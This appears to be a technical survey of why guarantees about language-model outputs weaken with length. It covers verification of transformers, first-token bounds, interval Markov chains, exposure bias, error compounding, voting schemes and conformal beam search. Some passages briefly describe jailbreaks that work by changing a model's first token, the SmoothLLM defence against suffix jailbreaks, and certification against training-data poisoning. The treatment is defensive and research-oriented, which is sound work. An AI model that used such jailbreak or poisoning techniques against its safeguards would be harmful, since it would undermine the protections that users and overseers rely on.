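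They tested TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language encoder, and sentiment classifiers with one to six layers on 1,400 verification tasks. They report the largest radius they could verify for each sentence, but no certified rates. On six-layer models, the optimised method verified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's. On the six-layer film-review model, it took about 16 minutes per task, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method.

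Ataei's method treats the scores and values of an attention head together, because the position that gains weight may be the one whose value falls. It covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but only one head at a time and on five short prompts. Ataei measured the gap between each bound and the worst case found, as a share of the range over which the head's output can move. When each input vector to a head could move by 0.1% of its length, the gap was at most 10% in every case. When the vectors could move by 2%, the gap was that small in only 24% of cases. CROWN's gap was typically 4 to 22 times as large. But Ataei's calculation took a median of 382 seconds for a head attending to 13 tokens, so all 144 heads would take about 15 hours for one position in one prompt. The results still wouldn't give a bound for the whole model.

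Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if both can vary within boxes. The problem is easier when the changes are limited to a list of substitutions, and for one head Ataei finds the exact worst case without trying every combination.

Zhang and colleagues have come closest to verifying a complete language model. They report end-to-end checks of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The checks fall short of a full proof because they rely on an error term that the researchers estimate by sampling and then double for safety. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 tests across GPT-2 and a smaller model. Large open-weight models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and handle contexts of many thousands of tokens. Current verifiers are therefore far from proving even a first-token bound for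 a deployed model over a useful region of prompts.

### Leaving the verified region

Suppose verifiers overcome all of these limits and prove a small ε for every prompt in a large region. The proof then covers the first token. To see what it implies for the rest of the text, let A be the verified region, the set of contexts in which the next token completes a violation with probability at most ε.

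Consider the step at which the first violation occurs. If the context at that step is in A, the proof applies, and by the union bound the total probability of such violations over T steps is at most Tε. If the context is not in A, then sampling must have left A at or before that step. Therefore

P(violation) ≤ Tε + P(some context falls outside A),

where only contexts before a violation count.

In the toy model, A can be the region from earlier, which contains every context that doesn't end in "dial", whatever its length, and has a limit of 0.01. In a three-token answer, sampling leaves A if the first token is "dial", with probability 0.10, or if the first two are "ask dial", with probability 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.089. The bound is 3 × 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.089 = 0.219. The true risk is 0.147, so the bound is loose but still informative.

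For a region of prompts with a fixed length n, the second term is 1 from the second token on, because the context then has more than n tokens. The bound becomes Tε + 1, which is vacuous however small ε is.

Much the same is true when the context window is full. If the model drops its oldest token each time it adds a new one, the length stays constant, but every remaining token moves one position earlier. Each position then holds a different token's embedding, usually far outside the original ball.

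A proof about a declared set of prompts likewise covers only that set. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks a mechanism for closing quotation marks in a specially constructed model at GPT-2 scale. It gives a counterexample from outside the declared set and notes that a different set of prompts needs new certificates.

When the region includes longer contexts, the exit probability can be small, but it still needs a bound. If an operator samples 1,000 answers to one prompt and none leaves the region, the exit probability for that prompt is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound covers only that prompt, whereas the verifier's result holds for every prompt in the region.

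### Two models with the same first-token bound

The bound would be vacuous even with a careful derivation. Suppose two models are given a region of prompts that ask for Ann's extension. For every prompt in the region, each model's first token is "Ann" with probability 0.999 and "4417" with probability 0.001. A perfect verifier would prove ε = 0.001 for both.

After "Ann", one model always continues "can't be reached by phone" and leaks the extension with probability 0.001. The other always continues "is on 4417" and leaks it with probability 1. (A plain softmax would leave a tiny probability for other continuations, which wouldn't noticeably change either figure.) Any limit on the leak probability derived from the first-token bound alone has to hold for both models, so it can't be below 1.

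The verifier could even perform exactly the same calculation for two such models. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each embedding to mark its position in the text, but predicting the first token after an n-token prompt doesn't use the vector for position n + 1. In principle, a designer could build two networks that differ only in their vectors for positions after n, and make those vectors determine whether the model refuses.

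In practice, the first token often indicates what follows. A model that begins with "Sorry" usually refuses, and one that begins with "Sure" usually complies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, note that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, often work by changing the first token. The first token is therefore worth protecting, but its link to the rest of the answer is a pattern observed in particular models, and the verifier hasn't proved it.

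### Verifying every reachable context

The direct repair is to run the verifier again for every context that sampling can reach. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of T tokens, there are

1 + V + V² + … + Vᵀ⁻¹

sequences of generated tokens to append to the prompt region, including the empty one. For V = 150,000 and two-token answers, that is 150,001 verifier runs. At one second each, they take almost two days. Three-token answers take about 700 years, and 20-token answers need around 10⁹⁸ runs. Even if sampling could choose between only two tokens at each step, a 20-token answer would need about a million runs and a 100-token answer about 10³⁰.

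A verifier could cover many continuations in one run by letting each generated position range over a box that contains every token's embedding. Then T runs would be enough, one for each length. But such a box is far larger than the balls that current verifiers can handle. Even a perfect verifier would only give the cap for the worst context in the box, and that cap was already vacuous in the toy model.

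Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can reduce the tree to a single path. Suppose a verifier proves that "Sorry" is the most probable first token for every prompt in the region. Every next context is then one of those prompts followed by "Sorry", so the verifier can use the same region with one known token appended. If the verifier repeats this proof successfully for T tokens, the model gives the same T-token answer to every prompt in the region. The proof fails at the first position where two prompts lead to different tokens.

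Ghitu and Wicker use the same step-by-step argument against a different threat, an attacker who tampers with the training data. They split the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every token. Changing one training example can affect only one vote, so a token with a large enough lead can't change. Because the certificate for token i assumes that all earlier tokens stay the same, they certify a whole passage by taking the weakest certificate among its tokens.

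With 20 voting models based on Gemma2-2B and up to five altered training examples, their strongest method certified the first token for 90.6% of prompts, but the average certified passage was only 3.2 tokens long. In the same setting, their basic method ruled out one particular harmful text for about 18 tokens, but a reworded version of that text would need its own certificate.

Work on changes to the prompt has mostly avoided this step-by-step problem or left it open. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks that end in a carefully chosen string of characters. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, then at least half of ten copies defeat it with probability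 99.4%. This guarantee covers complete responses, but it assumes that the attack fails whenever enough of the string's characters change. That assumption is itself a claim about complete responses, and nobody has proved it from the network's weights.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) calculates how large an input change a model can tolerate after K steps of written reasoning. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change as its input changes. These are hard to apply to token sampling, because a tiny change in the probabilities can replace one token with a completely different one. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens certificates against random, harmless changes to a prompt and leaves long-form generation to future work.

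### Propagating intervals through the tree

Suppose that a verifier did produce an interval for every next-token probability in every context, valid for all prompts in the region. The probability of one exact text then lies between the product of the lower ends and the product of the upper ends. If each token of a 20-token text has a probability in [0.45, 0.55], the text's probability lies between

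0.45²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.55²⁰ ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The upper limit is 55 times the lower one, because (0.55 / 0.45)²⁰ ≈ 55. For 100 tokens the ratio is about 500 million.

The range for an event can be much narrower, because the next-token probabilities in each context must add up to 1. If every token is either *a* or *b*, each with a probability in [0.45, 0.55], raising one probability lowers the other. The probability that more than half of 20 tokens are *b* then lies between 0.25 and 0.59. The range still widens with length, and for 1,000 tokens it runs from 0.0007 to 0.9992.

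An interval Markov chain is the standard mathematical model for this kind of calculation. An ordinary Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes generation as such a chain, in which each state is a whole context. In an interval Markov chain, each probability can lie anywhere in a given interval, as long as the probabilities leaving a state add up to 1. The goal is to find the highest probability of ever entering a bad state. In model checking, the automated verification of such systems, this is called a reachability problem. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to harmful outputs.

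To find the highest completion risk, the checker works backwards through the tree as before. In each context it gives every token its minimum probability, then hands out the rest to the riskiest tokens first, up to their maximums. For the lowest risk, it starts with the safest tokens. Suppose the toy model's probabilities are known only within these intervals:

| Context | "ask" | "dial" | "4417" |
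|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone, or ending in "ask" | 0.80–0.95 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.005–0.015 |
| Ending in "dial" | 0.20–0.40 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.50–0.70 |

With one token left, the highest risk is 0.70 after "dial" and 0.015 after "ask". With two tokens left after "dial", the checker gives "4417" its maximum of 0.70. "Ask" needs at least 0.20, which leaves 0.10 for "dial", so the highest risk is

0.70 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.015 = 0.773.

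Continuing to the root gives a highest risk of 0.242, and the corresponding lowest risk is 0.065. The exact risk for the original table was 0.147.

This calculation can be too pessimistic when the intervals come from a region of prompts. "Dial" may be most probable at the first step under one prompt, while "4417" is most probable at the second step under another. The interval chain combines both maximums in the same answer, even though a real answer has only one prompt. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a similar problem inside a network, where a verifier can combine worst cases that no single input produces together.

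The chain also needs an interval in every context, so it doesn't reduce the number of verifier runs. The checker can assign a completion risk of 1 to any context the verifier hasn't covered. This keeps the result valid but brings back the exit term from the earlier inequality. If the verifier has covered only the prompts, every context after the first token has risk 1, and so does the root.

The closest published work appears to use ordinary Markov chains. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, build a chain from a model's token-by-token output for one input at a time. The chain covers only part of what the model can generate, so the result for each input is an interval that contains the true probability. They combine the verdicts for many inputs into a curve showing how widely a requirement holds. One of their test cases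 is a GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps and has 100% test accuracy. The method measures the probability of outputs that sampling can produce but greedy decoding never does.

For a single prompt, bound propagation is unnecessary because forward passes give exact next-token probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues address the remaining problem, the tree of possible continuations.

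## Error rates measured on reference text, applied to the model's own text

Developers often know a model's error rate only as an average over text that people wrote. At each position, an evaluator compares the model's prediction with the writer's next token. In use, the model continues its own text, which may lead to contexts that no human writer produced. An average over human contexts can still give a guarantee about whole generated texts if it measures the difference between full next-token distributions, but the guarantee is usually too weak for rare harms.

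### Swapping authors one token at a time

Call the process that wrote the test texts the reference. It can be a human author, an expert or another model. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Let dₜ be the average distance between the model's and the reference's next-token distributions at step t, over contexts that the reference writes. Now imagine texts with two authors: the reference writes the first k tokens and the model writes the rest. At k = 0 the model writes everything, and at k = T the reference does. Raising k from t − 1 to t changes only who writes token t. The reference wrote the context in both cases, and the same model continues afterwards, so the probability of any event E changes by at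 most dₜ. Adding up the T changes gives

|P_model(E) − P_reference(E)| ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T.

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) proves this inequality and builds a training method on it. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses the same swapping argument to show that enforcing a constraint approximately, with error ε per token, distorts whole texts by at most Tε.

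The toy model shows why the evaluator has to compare whole distributions. Suppose the reference is a receptionist who always answers "ask ask ask". At each token of this answer, the model gives "ask" probability 0.89, so the distance is 0.11 per token and the bound for three tokens is 0.33. The receptionist never leaks the extension and the model leaks it with probability 0.147, which is within the bound. An evaluator who recorded only the probability of "4417" in the receptionist's contexts would measure 0.01 per token and miss the leaks that follow "dial", a word the receptionist never writes.

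### Why the bound can't protect against rare harms

If the average difference is 0.001 per token, the inequality allows a shift of 0.5 over 500 tokens. So if one human letter in a million contains a private number, the upper bound on the share of the model's letters that contain one is 0.500001.

A better proof wouldn't help, because a model could differ from the reference by 0.5 at one token and match it exactly at the other 499, which gives the same average of 0.001. If that token begins a leak, half of the model's letters would leak. To limit the shift to one in a million, the average difference would have to be 2 × 10⁻⁹ per token.

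A worst-case cap of ε on the probability of a forbidden token at each step also gives a bound of Tε over T tokens, but that bound counts only harmful tokens, while total variation counts every difference in wording. A model that usually writes "begins" where the reference usually has "starts" is therefore far from the reference in total variation without being dangerous.

The alternative is to directly estimate the distance between two models' distributions over whole texts. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. They point out that two serving programs can produce different distributions from the same weights, and that the distance limits how much any test result can change. If both models' next-token probabilities are available, estimating the distance for texts of T tokens with error at most ε takes a number of queries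 proportional to T/ε². For 500 tokens and an error of 10⁻⁶, that is 5 × 10¹⁴ queries, ignoring constants. Direct estimation therefore suits ordinary quality comparisons much better than rare harms.

### Total cost and the probability of any error

Robotics researchers have studied the same mismatch in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's recorded decisions and then acts on its own. A small steering error can take a self-driving car to a part of the road that the recordings don't cover. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if the learner errs at rate ε in situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of later steps that error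 can affect.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case in which this quadratic growth occurs. The expected number of mistakes there is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε) + 1/2.

The formula fits a simple copying task with two symbols. Every correct token equals the one before it, and the model copies its own last token with probability 1 − ε and otherwise writes the other symbol. With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, it makes about 92 mistakes on average. It would average 0.5 mistakes in a test that always supplied the correct previous token.

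Yet the probability that the model makes any mistake is only 39%. Until its first deviation, the model has been only in situations the expert would have been in, so the error rate measured on the expert's text still applies. By the union bound, the probability of any deviation is at most Tε, here 50%. (If the expert chooses at random, the total-variation inequality replaces the union bound.) A leak counts once however much text follows it, so Tε is the relevant bound. The T²ε bound matters for quantities that add up over the text, such as the number of insecure lines in a program.

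Training the learner on situations it produces itself can remove the extra factor. In DAgger, the method of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, the current learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation that arises, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far. Suppose the final learner has error rate ε in situations it produces itself, and one error adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over T steps, the learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small even for long tasks.

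For a leak, u is 1 because no expert can undo it, so the result is the union bound again. DAgger doesn't improve the dependence on length here, but ε now describes the contexts the model itself produces. An evaluator can measure the error rate in those contexts without retraining by counting violations in sampled answers, though the sample may miss rare contexts.

### Guarantees that don't grow with length

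Both Tε and T²ε begin with an error rate per step and multiply it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid the multiplication by analysing whole sequences from the start. Standard language-model training looks for the model that gives the training texts the highest probability. Foster and colleagues measure the outcome by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all texts x. With n training texts and N candidate models, one of which is the reference itself, this distance is at most

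2 ln(N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training texts. The length T doesn't appear, because a longer text also provides more evidence against a wrong candidate.

If the reference always makes the same choice in the same context, the model's expected score falls short of the reference's by at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n, where R is the range of the total score for a text. With N = 1,000,000 candidates, n = 100,000 texts, δ = 1% and R = 1, the shortfall is at most about 0.15%, however long the texts are.

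The result requires that the candidates include the reference and that the total score stay within a fixed range. The candidates must also share parameters across steps, as transformers do, because otherwise ln N usually grows with T. A yes-or-no harm has a range of R = 1, but a penalty of up to 1 per token has R = T, so the bound depends on length again. When the reference makes random choices, the bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n.

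The number of candidates is also a problem for large models. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so ln N is about 11 billion, and the bound excludes nothing until there are about 90 billion training texts. Finer measures of complexity, which Foster and colleagues also use, can reduce the number of texts needed.

Rare harms remain difficult to bound even in the favourable example. Foster and colleagues use a lemma implying that the model's probability of harm is at most the squared Hellinger distance between the model and the reference plus twice the reference's probability of harm. With a million candidates and 100,000 texts, that squared distance can be 0.00037, so a harm with probability one in a million under the reference could be about 370 times as likely under the model.

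In their experiments, a simulated walker and an Atari player did not get noticeably worse as the task grew longer, but a transformer that had to close brackets in the right order did. Longer bracket strings need a more complex model, so the set of candidate models has to grow with the length.

No set of candidate models is likely to contain the exact process behind human writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the reference is not among the candidates. For texts of T tokens, next-token training can then choose a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the reference is roughly T times that of the best candidate. Every training objective that adds up a loss per token has this weakness in the worst case. Other methods could avoid it with unlimited computation, but for a simple class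 of linear models, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length.

### LeCun's argument

The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers language models that write token by token fundamentally flawed because their chance of error grows with the length of the answer. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) lets e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of T tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. LeCun calls this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still calling such models doomed in September 2025.

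Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, half of all answers contain an error after roughly ln 2 / e tokens, or about 70 tokens for e = 1% and 700 for e = 0.1%.

The argument depends on a steady error rate and on errors being permanent. It doesn't need independence, since Majumdar proves the lower bound on failure without assuming it.

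*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) disputes the assumption that every token has the same error rate. It cites earlier work in which only 5–10% of tokens are "key" tokens that depend on distant context, while the others become nearly certain. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and 950 others with a rate of 10⁻⁵. The whole answer is correct with probability 60%. A uniform error rate with the same average gives the same probability, so concentrating errors in key tokens doesn't help by itself. It helps if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. A 10,000-token answer with 100 key tokens is correct with probability 33%, compared with 0.6% if the shorter answer's average error rate applied throughout. If key tokens remained a fixed 5–10% of the text, this advantage would disappear.

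### When the model can repair an error

A two-state model shows what happens if errors aren't permanent. At each step, a correct text becomes faulty with probability e, and a faulty text becomes correct again with probability r. After T steps,

P(correct) = 1 − e / (e + r) · (1 − (1 − e − r)ᵀ).

For e = 0.001 the results are:

| Repair probability r | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
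| 0 (LeCun's case) | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 90.9% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

If each step has any chance of repairing an error, the probability of a correct ending levels off at r / (e + r) instead of falling to zero. With a repair probability of 5% per step, an error lasts 20 steps on average, and the finished text is correct 98% of the time at every length in the table.

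A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed* makes a similar reply, that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. This works for a sum or a proof, where only the final version matters, but not for persistent violations such as leaks. These have r = 0, so the top row of the table applies however good the model is at correcting itself.

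Repair also requires a way to detect the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of systems for long tasks, reports that self-correction without an outside check doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. Miranda suggests comparing the two formulas with success rates measured at different lengths, for models working with an outside check such as the proof checker Lean.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

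Early experiments disagreed about whether a model's own mistakes make its later text worse. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found some loss of quality when models continued their own text, but the loss didn't grow as the text got longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the predictability of GPT-2's text drifted as generation went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors did accumulate, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts reference text, doesn't capture this.

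*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect by changing the history. Each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up the matching number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

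Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often.

The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had barely reduced their accuracy. Accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed it, and prompting models to check their answers didn't fully solve it. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because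 these models were trained for task success, or because their earlier reasoning was removed from the context.

Newer studies look at agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science. After a wrong step, the next is roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Hard tasks may account for part of this ratio, since they produce many errors whatever the history contains. Sinha and colleagues ruled out that explanation for their own task by using artificial histories. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), first errors came early and accuracy per step never recovered, which corresponds to r = 0 in the two-state model.

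Other work finds departures from a constant error rate without relying on earlier visible mistakes. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops faster than (1 − e)ᵀ beyond a length typically between 10 and 300. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute errors on such tasks to small inaccuracies in attention that build up until they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on various tasks, with some exceptions.

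Self-conditioning has no effect on the probability of a first error, because there is no earlier error to cause it. It matters for safety when a harmless slip comes before a harmful token. Suppose a model slips with probability 0.001 per token and never recovers, and each token is harmful with probability 10⁻⁶ before the slip and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ after it. An evaluator who tests the model only on error-free reference text would predict a 0.1% risk of harm over 1,000 tokens, but the actual risk is about 0.58%.

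### Voting and checking between steps

A system can stop errors from building up by correcting each step before starting the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, at an error rate of one in a thousand per move, the chance of completing it without a mistake would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

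Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so no history of mistakes can build up. Several calls propose the same move, and the system accepts a proposal once it has k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the accepted move is right with probability

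1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the error rate per move falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, and the risk over the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system completed all the moves without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, with k = 3.

The formula assumes that errors in votes on the same move are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that this wasn't quite true. If the errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves, but these double errors happened much more often when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding such answers reduced the number of double errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

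Voting can also increase errors. If the right move gets 40% of the votes on average and one wrong move gets the rest, choosing the first move to lead by three votes gives the right move 23% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) reports this failure in a checkers puzzle, where the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer at certain hard steps, so more votes don't help. Letting the model look several steps ahead and combining the results allowed it to solve longer puzzles.

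Open-ended writing rarely has one right next step to vote for, so it needs a checker that can recognise a bad step. Majumdar proves that a perfect checker, which corrects deviations as it finds them, never makes error build-up worse. Such a checker is plausible for code, where many mistakes show up close to where they occur, but much less so for a poem, whose quality depends on lines the model hasn't written yet.

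An imperfect checker can still improve a per-token bound. If a harmful token has probability at most 10⁻⁴ in every context, and the checker misses at most 1% of harmful tokens in every context, harmful tokens get through at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per token. The union bound over 10,000 tokens then falls from 100% to about 1%. But developers usually measure a checker's miss rate on a fixed set of test examples, so that rate is also an average over reference text. The model may produce harmful tokens in contexts where the checker misses far more than 1% of them.

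## Conformal beam search: a coverage guarantee that shrinks with length

Conformal prediction also measures a model's errors on reference text, but it returns a set of candidate answers instead of one sampled answer. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the correct answer, and the method guarantees a minimum coverage that the developer chooses. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) extends the method to texts that a model writes token by token. The extended method's guarantee has the same form as the product bound, so it weakens with each token.

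### A threshold from held-out examples

Suppose a company uses a model to send each incoming letter to one of 40 departments. The model gives every department a probability, but nobody knows how reliable these probabilities are. The developer takes 19 letters not used in training, looks up the right department for each, and records the probability the model gave that department. The three lowest of these scores are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.15. The developer uses the second-lowest, 0.08, as the threshold, so for a new letter the system returns every department with a probability of at least 0.08.

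This set contains the right department with probability 90%. If the new letter comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set omits the right department only if that score is among the two lowest, which has probability 2/20. In general, with N calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, where k is α(N + 1) rounded down. Ignoring ties, the set omits the right answer with probability k/(N + 1), which is at most α.

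The argument works for a bad model too. Such a model often gives the right department a low probability, so the threshold falls and the sets get larger. But the argument requires the old and new letters to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 20 letters is equally probable.

The 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new letters, so an unlucky choice of 19 letters can give a threshold that is much too high. With 1,000 examples, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

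### One threshold per token

A system can check each of 40 departments against a threshold, but it can't check every possible text. Beam search, a standard alternative to sampling, keeps a fixed number of partial texts. At each step, it extends each one by one token and keeps the most probable results. It can drop the correct text early if enough wrong ones are more probable at that point.

Deutschmann and colleagues replace the fixed number with a threshold at each step, and call the result dynamic conformal beam search. Calibration uses inputs with known correct texts. At step 1, the developer scores the first token of each correct text by the model's probability, removes the lowest-scoring fraction α of the examples, and sets the first threshold to the highest score among those removed. At step 2, the developer scores the first two tokens of each remaining text, adjusting the probability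 for length, and again removes the lowest-scoring fraction α. This repeats up to a maximum length T.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, five steps go as follows:

| Step | Examples at the start | Removed | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 50 | 949 |
| 2 | 949 | 47 | 902 |
| 3 | 902 | 45 | 857 |
| 4 | 857 | 42 | 815 |
| 5 | 815 | 40 | 775 |

To answer a new input, the system keeps every first token that reaches the first threshold, extends each by every possible token, keeps the two-token texts that reach the second threshold, and so on. It stops when all the texts in the set have ended or reached length T.

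Wrong texts can enlarge the set but can't displace the correct one, because the method compares each text with a threshold rather than with other texts. Whether the correct text stays in the set therefore depends only on the model's predictions in that text's own contexts, and the calibration examples provide the same kind of context. The model's behaviour after its own mistakes affects the size of the set but not its coverage.

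The steps still depend on one another, since a text with an improbable first token tends to have a low score at step 2 as well. Calibrating step 2 only on examples that passed the first threshold accounts for this. A new correct text must pass the same threshold to reach step 2, and if it does, it is exchangeable with those examples, however strongly the two scores are related.

### How the guarantee depends on length

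Let N₀ be the number of calibration examples, kₜ the number removed at step t, and Nₜ the number that survive it. A new correct text that has reached step t is one of Nₜ₋₁ + 1 exchangeable texts, and it fails if its score is among the kₜ lowest. It therefore passes with probability (Nₜ + 1)/(Nₜ₋₁ + 1). When these fractions are multiplied over all T steps, everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator:

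P(correct text in the set) = (N_T + 1)/(N₀ + 1) = 1 − (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_T)/(N₀ + 1).

In this example, 224 of the 999 calibration examples drop out, so the coverage is 1 − 224/1,000 = 0.776. Because kₜ is never more than α(Nₜ₋₁ + 1), each fraction is at least 1 − α, and the coverage is at least (1 − α)ᵀ. For five steps that bound is 0.774, slightly below 0.776 because kₜ is rounded down.

If the developer instead calibrated every threshold on all 999 examples, the union bound would still guarantee coverage of 1 − Tα. But an example could fall below several thresholds, and the exact coverage would depend on how often this happened. Calibrating on survivors removes each example only once, so the total number removed is known in advance. Deutschmann and colleagues take this result from a theorem John Tukey published in 1947.

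| Length T | Guarantee with α = 0.05 | α for a guarantee of 0.9 | Smallest calibration set for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.021 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.0021 | 499 |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00021 | 4,999 |

The last column follows from the exact formula. A step that removes no calibration example has no threshold, so every continuation stays and the set grows by a factor of the vocabulary size. Setting a threshold at every step removes at least T examples, and a guarantee of 0.9 allows removing at most a tenth of N₀ + 1. A miss rate of one in a million over 1,000 tokens would require about a billion examples.

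At these minimum sizes, a single example sets each threshold. With 499 examples and 50 removed, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around 90%.

### Additions and chemical reactions

Deutschmann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with one correct answer per input. In the first, a model with 220 million parameters added two whole numbers, giving answers of up to 5 tokens. In the second, a smaller model predicted the product of a chemical reaction, written as a string of up to 50 tokens. Each run used roughly 9,000 calibration and 1,500 test examples.

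| Task | α | Guaranteed coverage | Observed coverage | Average number of texts in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.01 | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Additions | 0.02 | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| Additions | 0.05 | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 0.005 | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| Reactions | 0.01 | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

The average coverage was above the guarantee in every row. The largest gap, nearly 9 percentage points, was for reactions with α = 0.01. Rounding explains less than one point of it. The rest probably comes from short answers. The guarantee counts all 50 thresholds, but the system stops once every text in the set has ended, so the later thresholds never apply. Larger sets are more likely to contain an unfinished text, which fits the smaller gaps at stricter settings. Deutschmann and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for groups of similar length.

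For reactions, halving α raised coverage by 11 percentage points but made the average set 11 times as large, and many sets held more than 100 texts. The method has no upper limit on set size.

Ordinary beam search with a fixed beam of 5 texts contained the right answer for 96.1% of additions, the same coverage that the dynamic method reached with 10.4 texts on average. For reactions the dynamic method did better, matching the coverage of a fixed beam of 10 with about 4 texts on average. A fixed beam can also have a guarantee that doesn't shrink with length, because the developer can measure directly how often the beam contains the correct text. But no choice of threshold can raise that rate, which was 70% for reactions with a beam of 10.

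### Calibrating whole sequences

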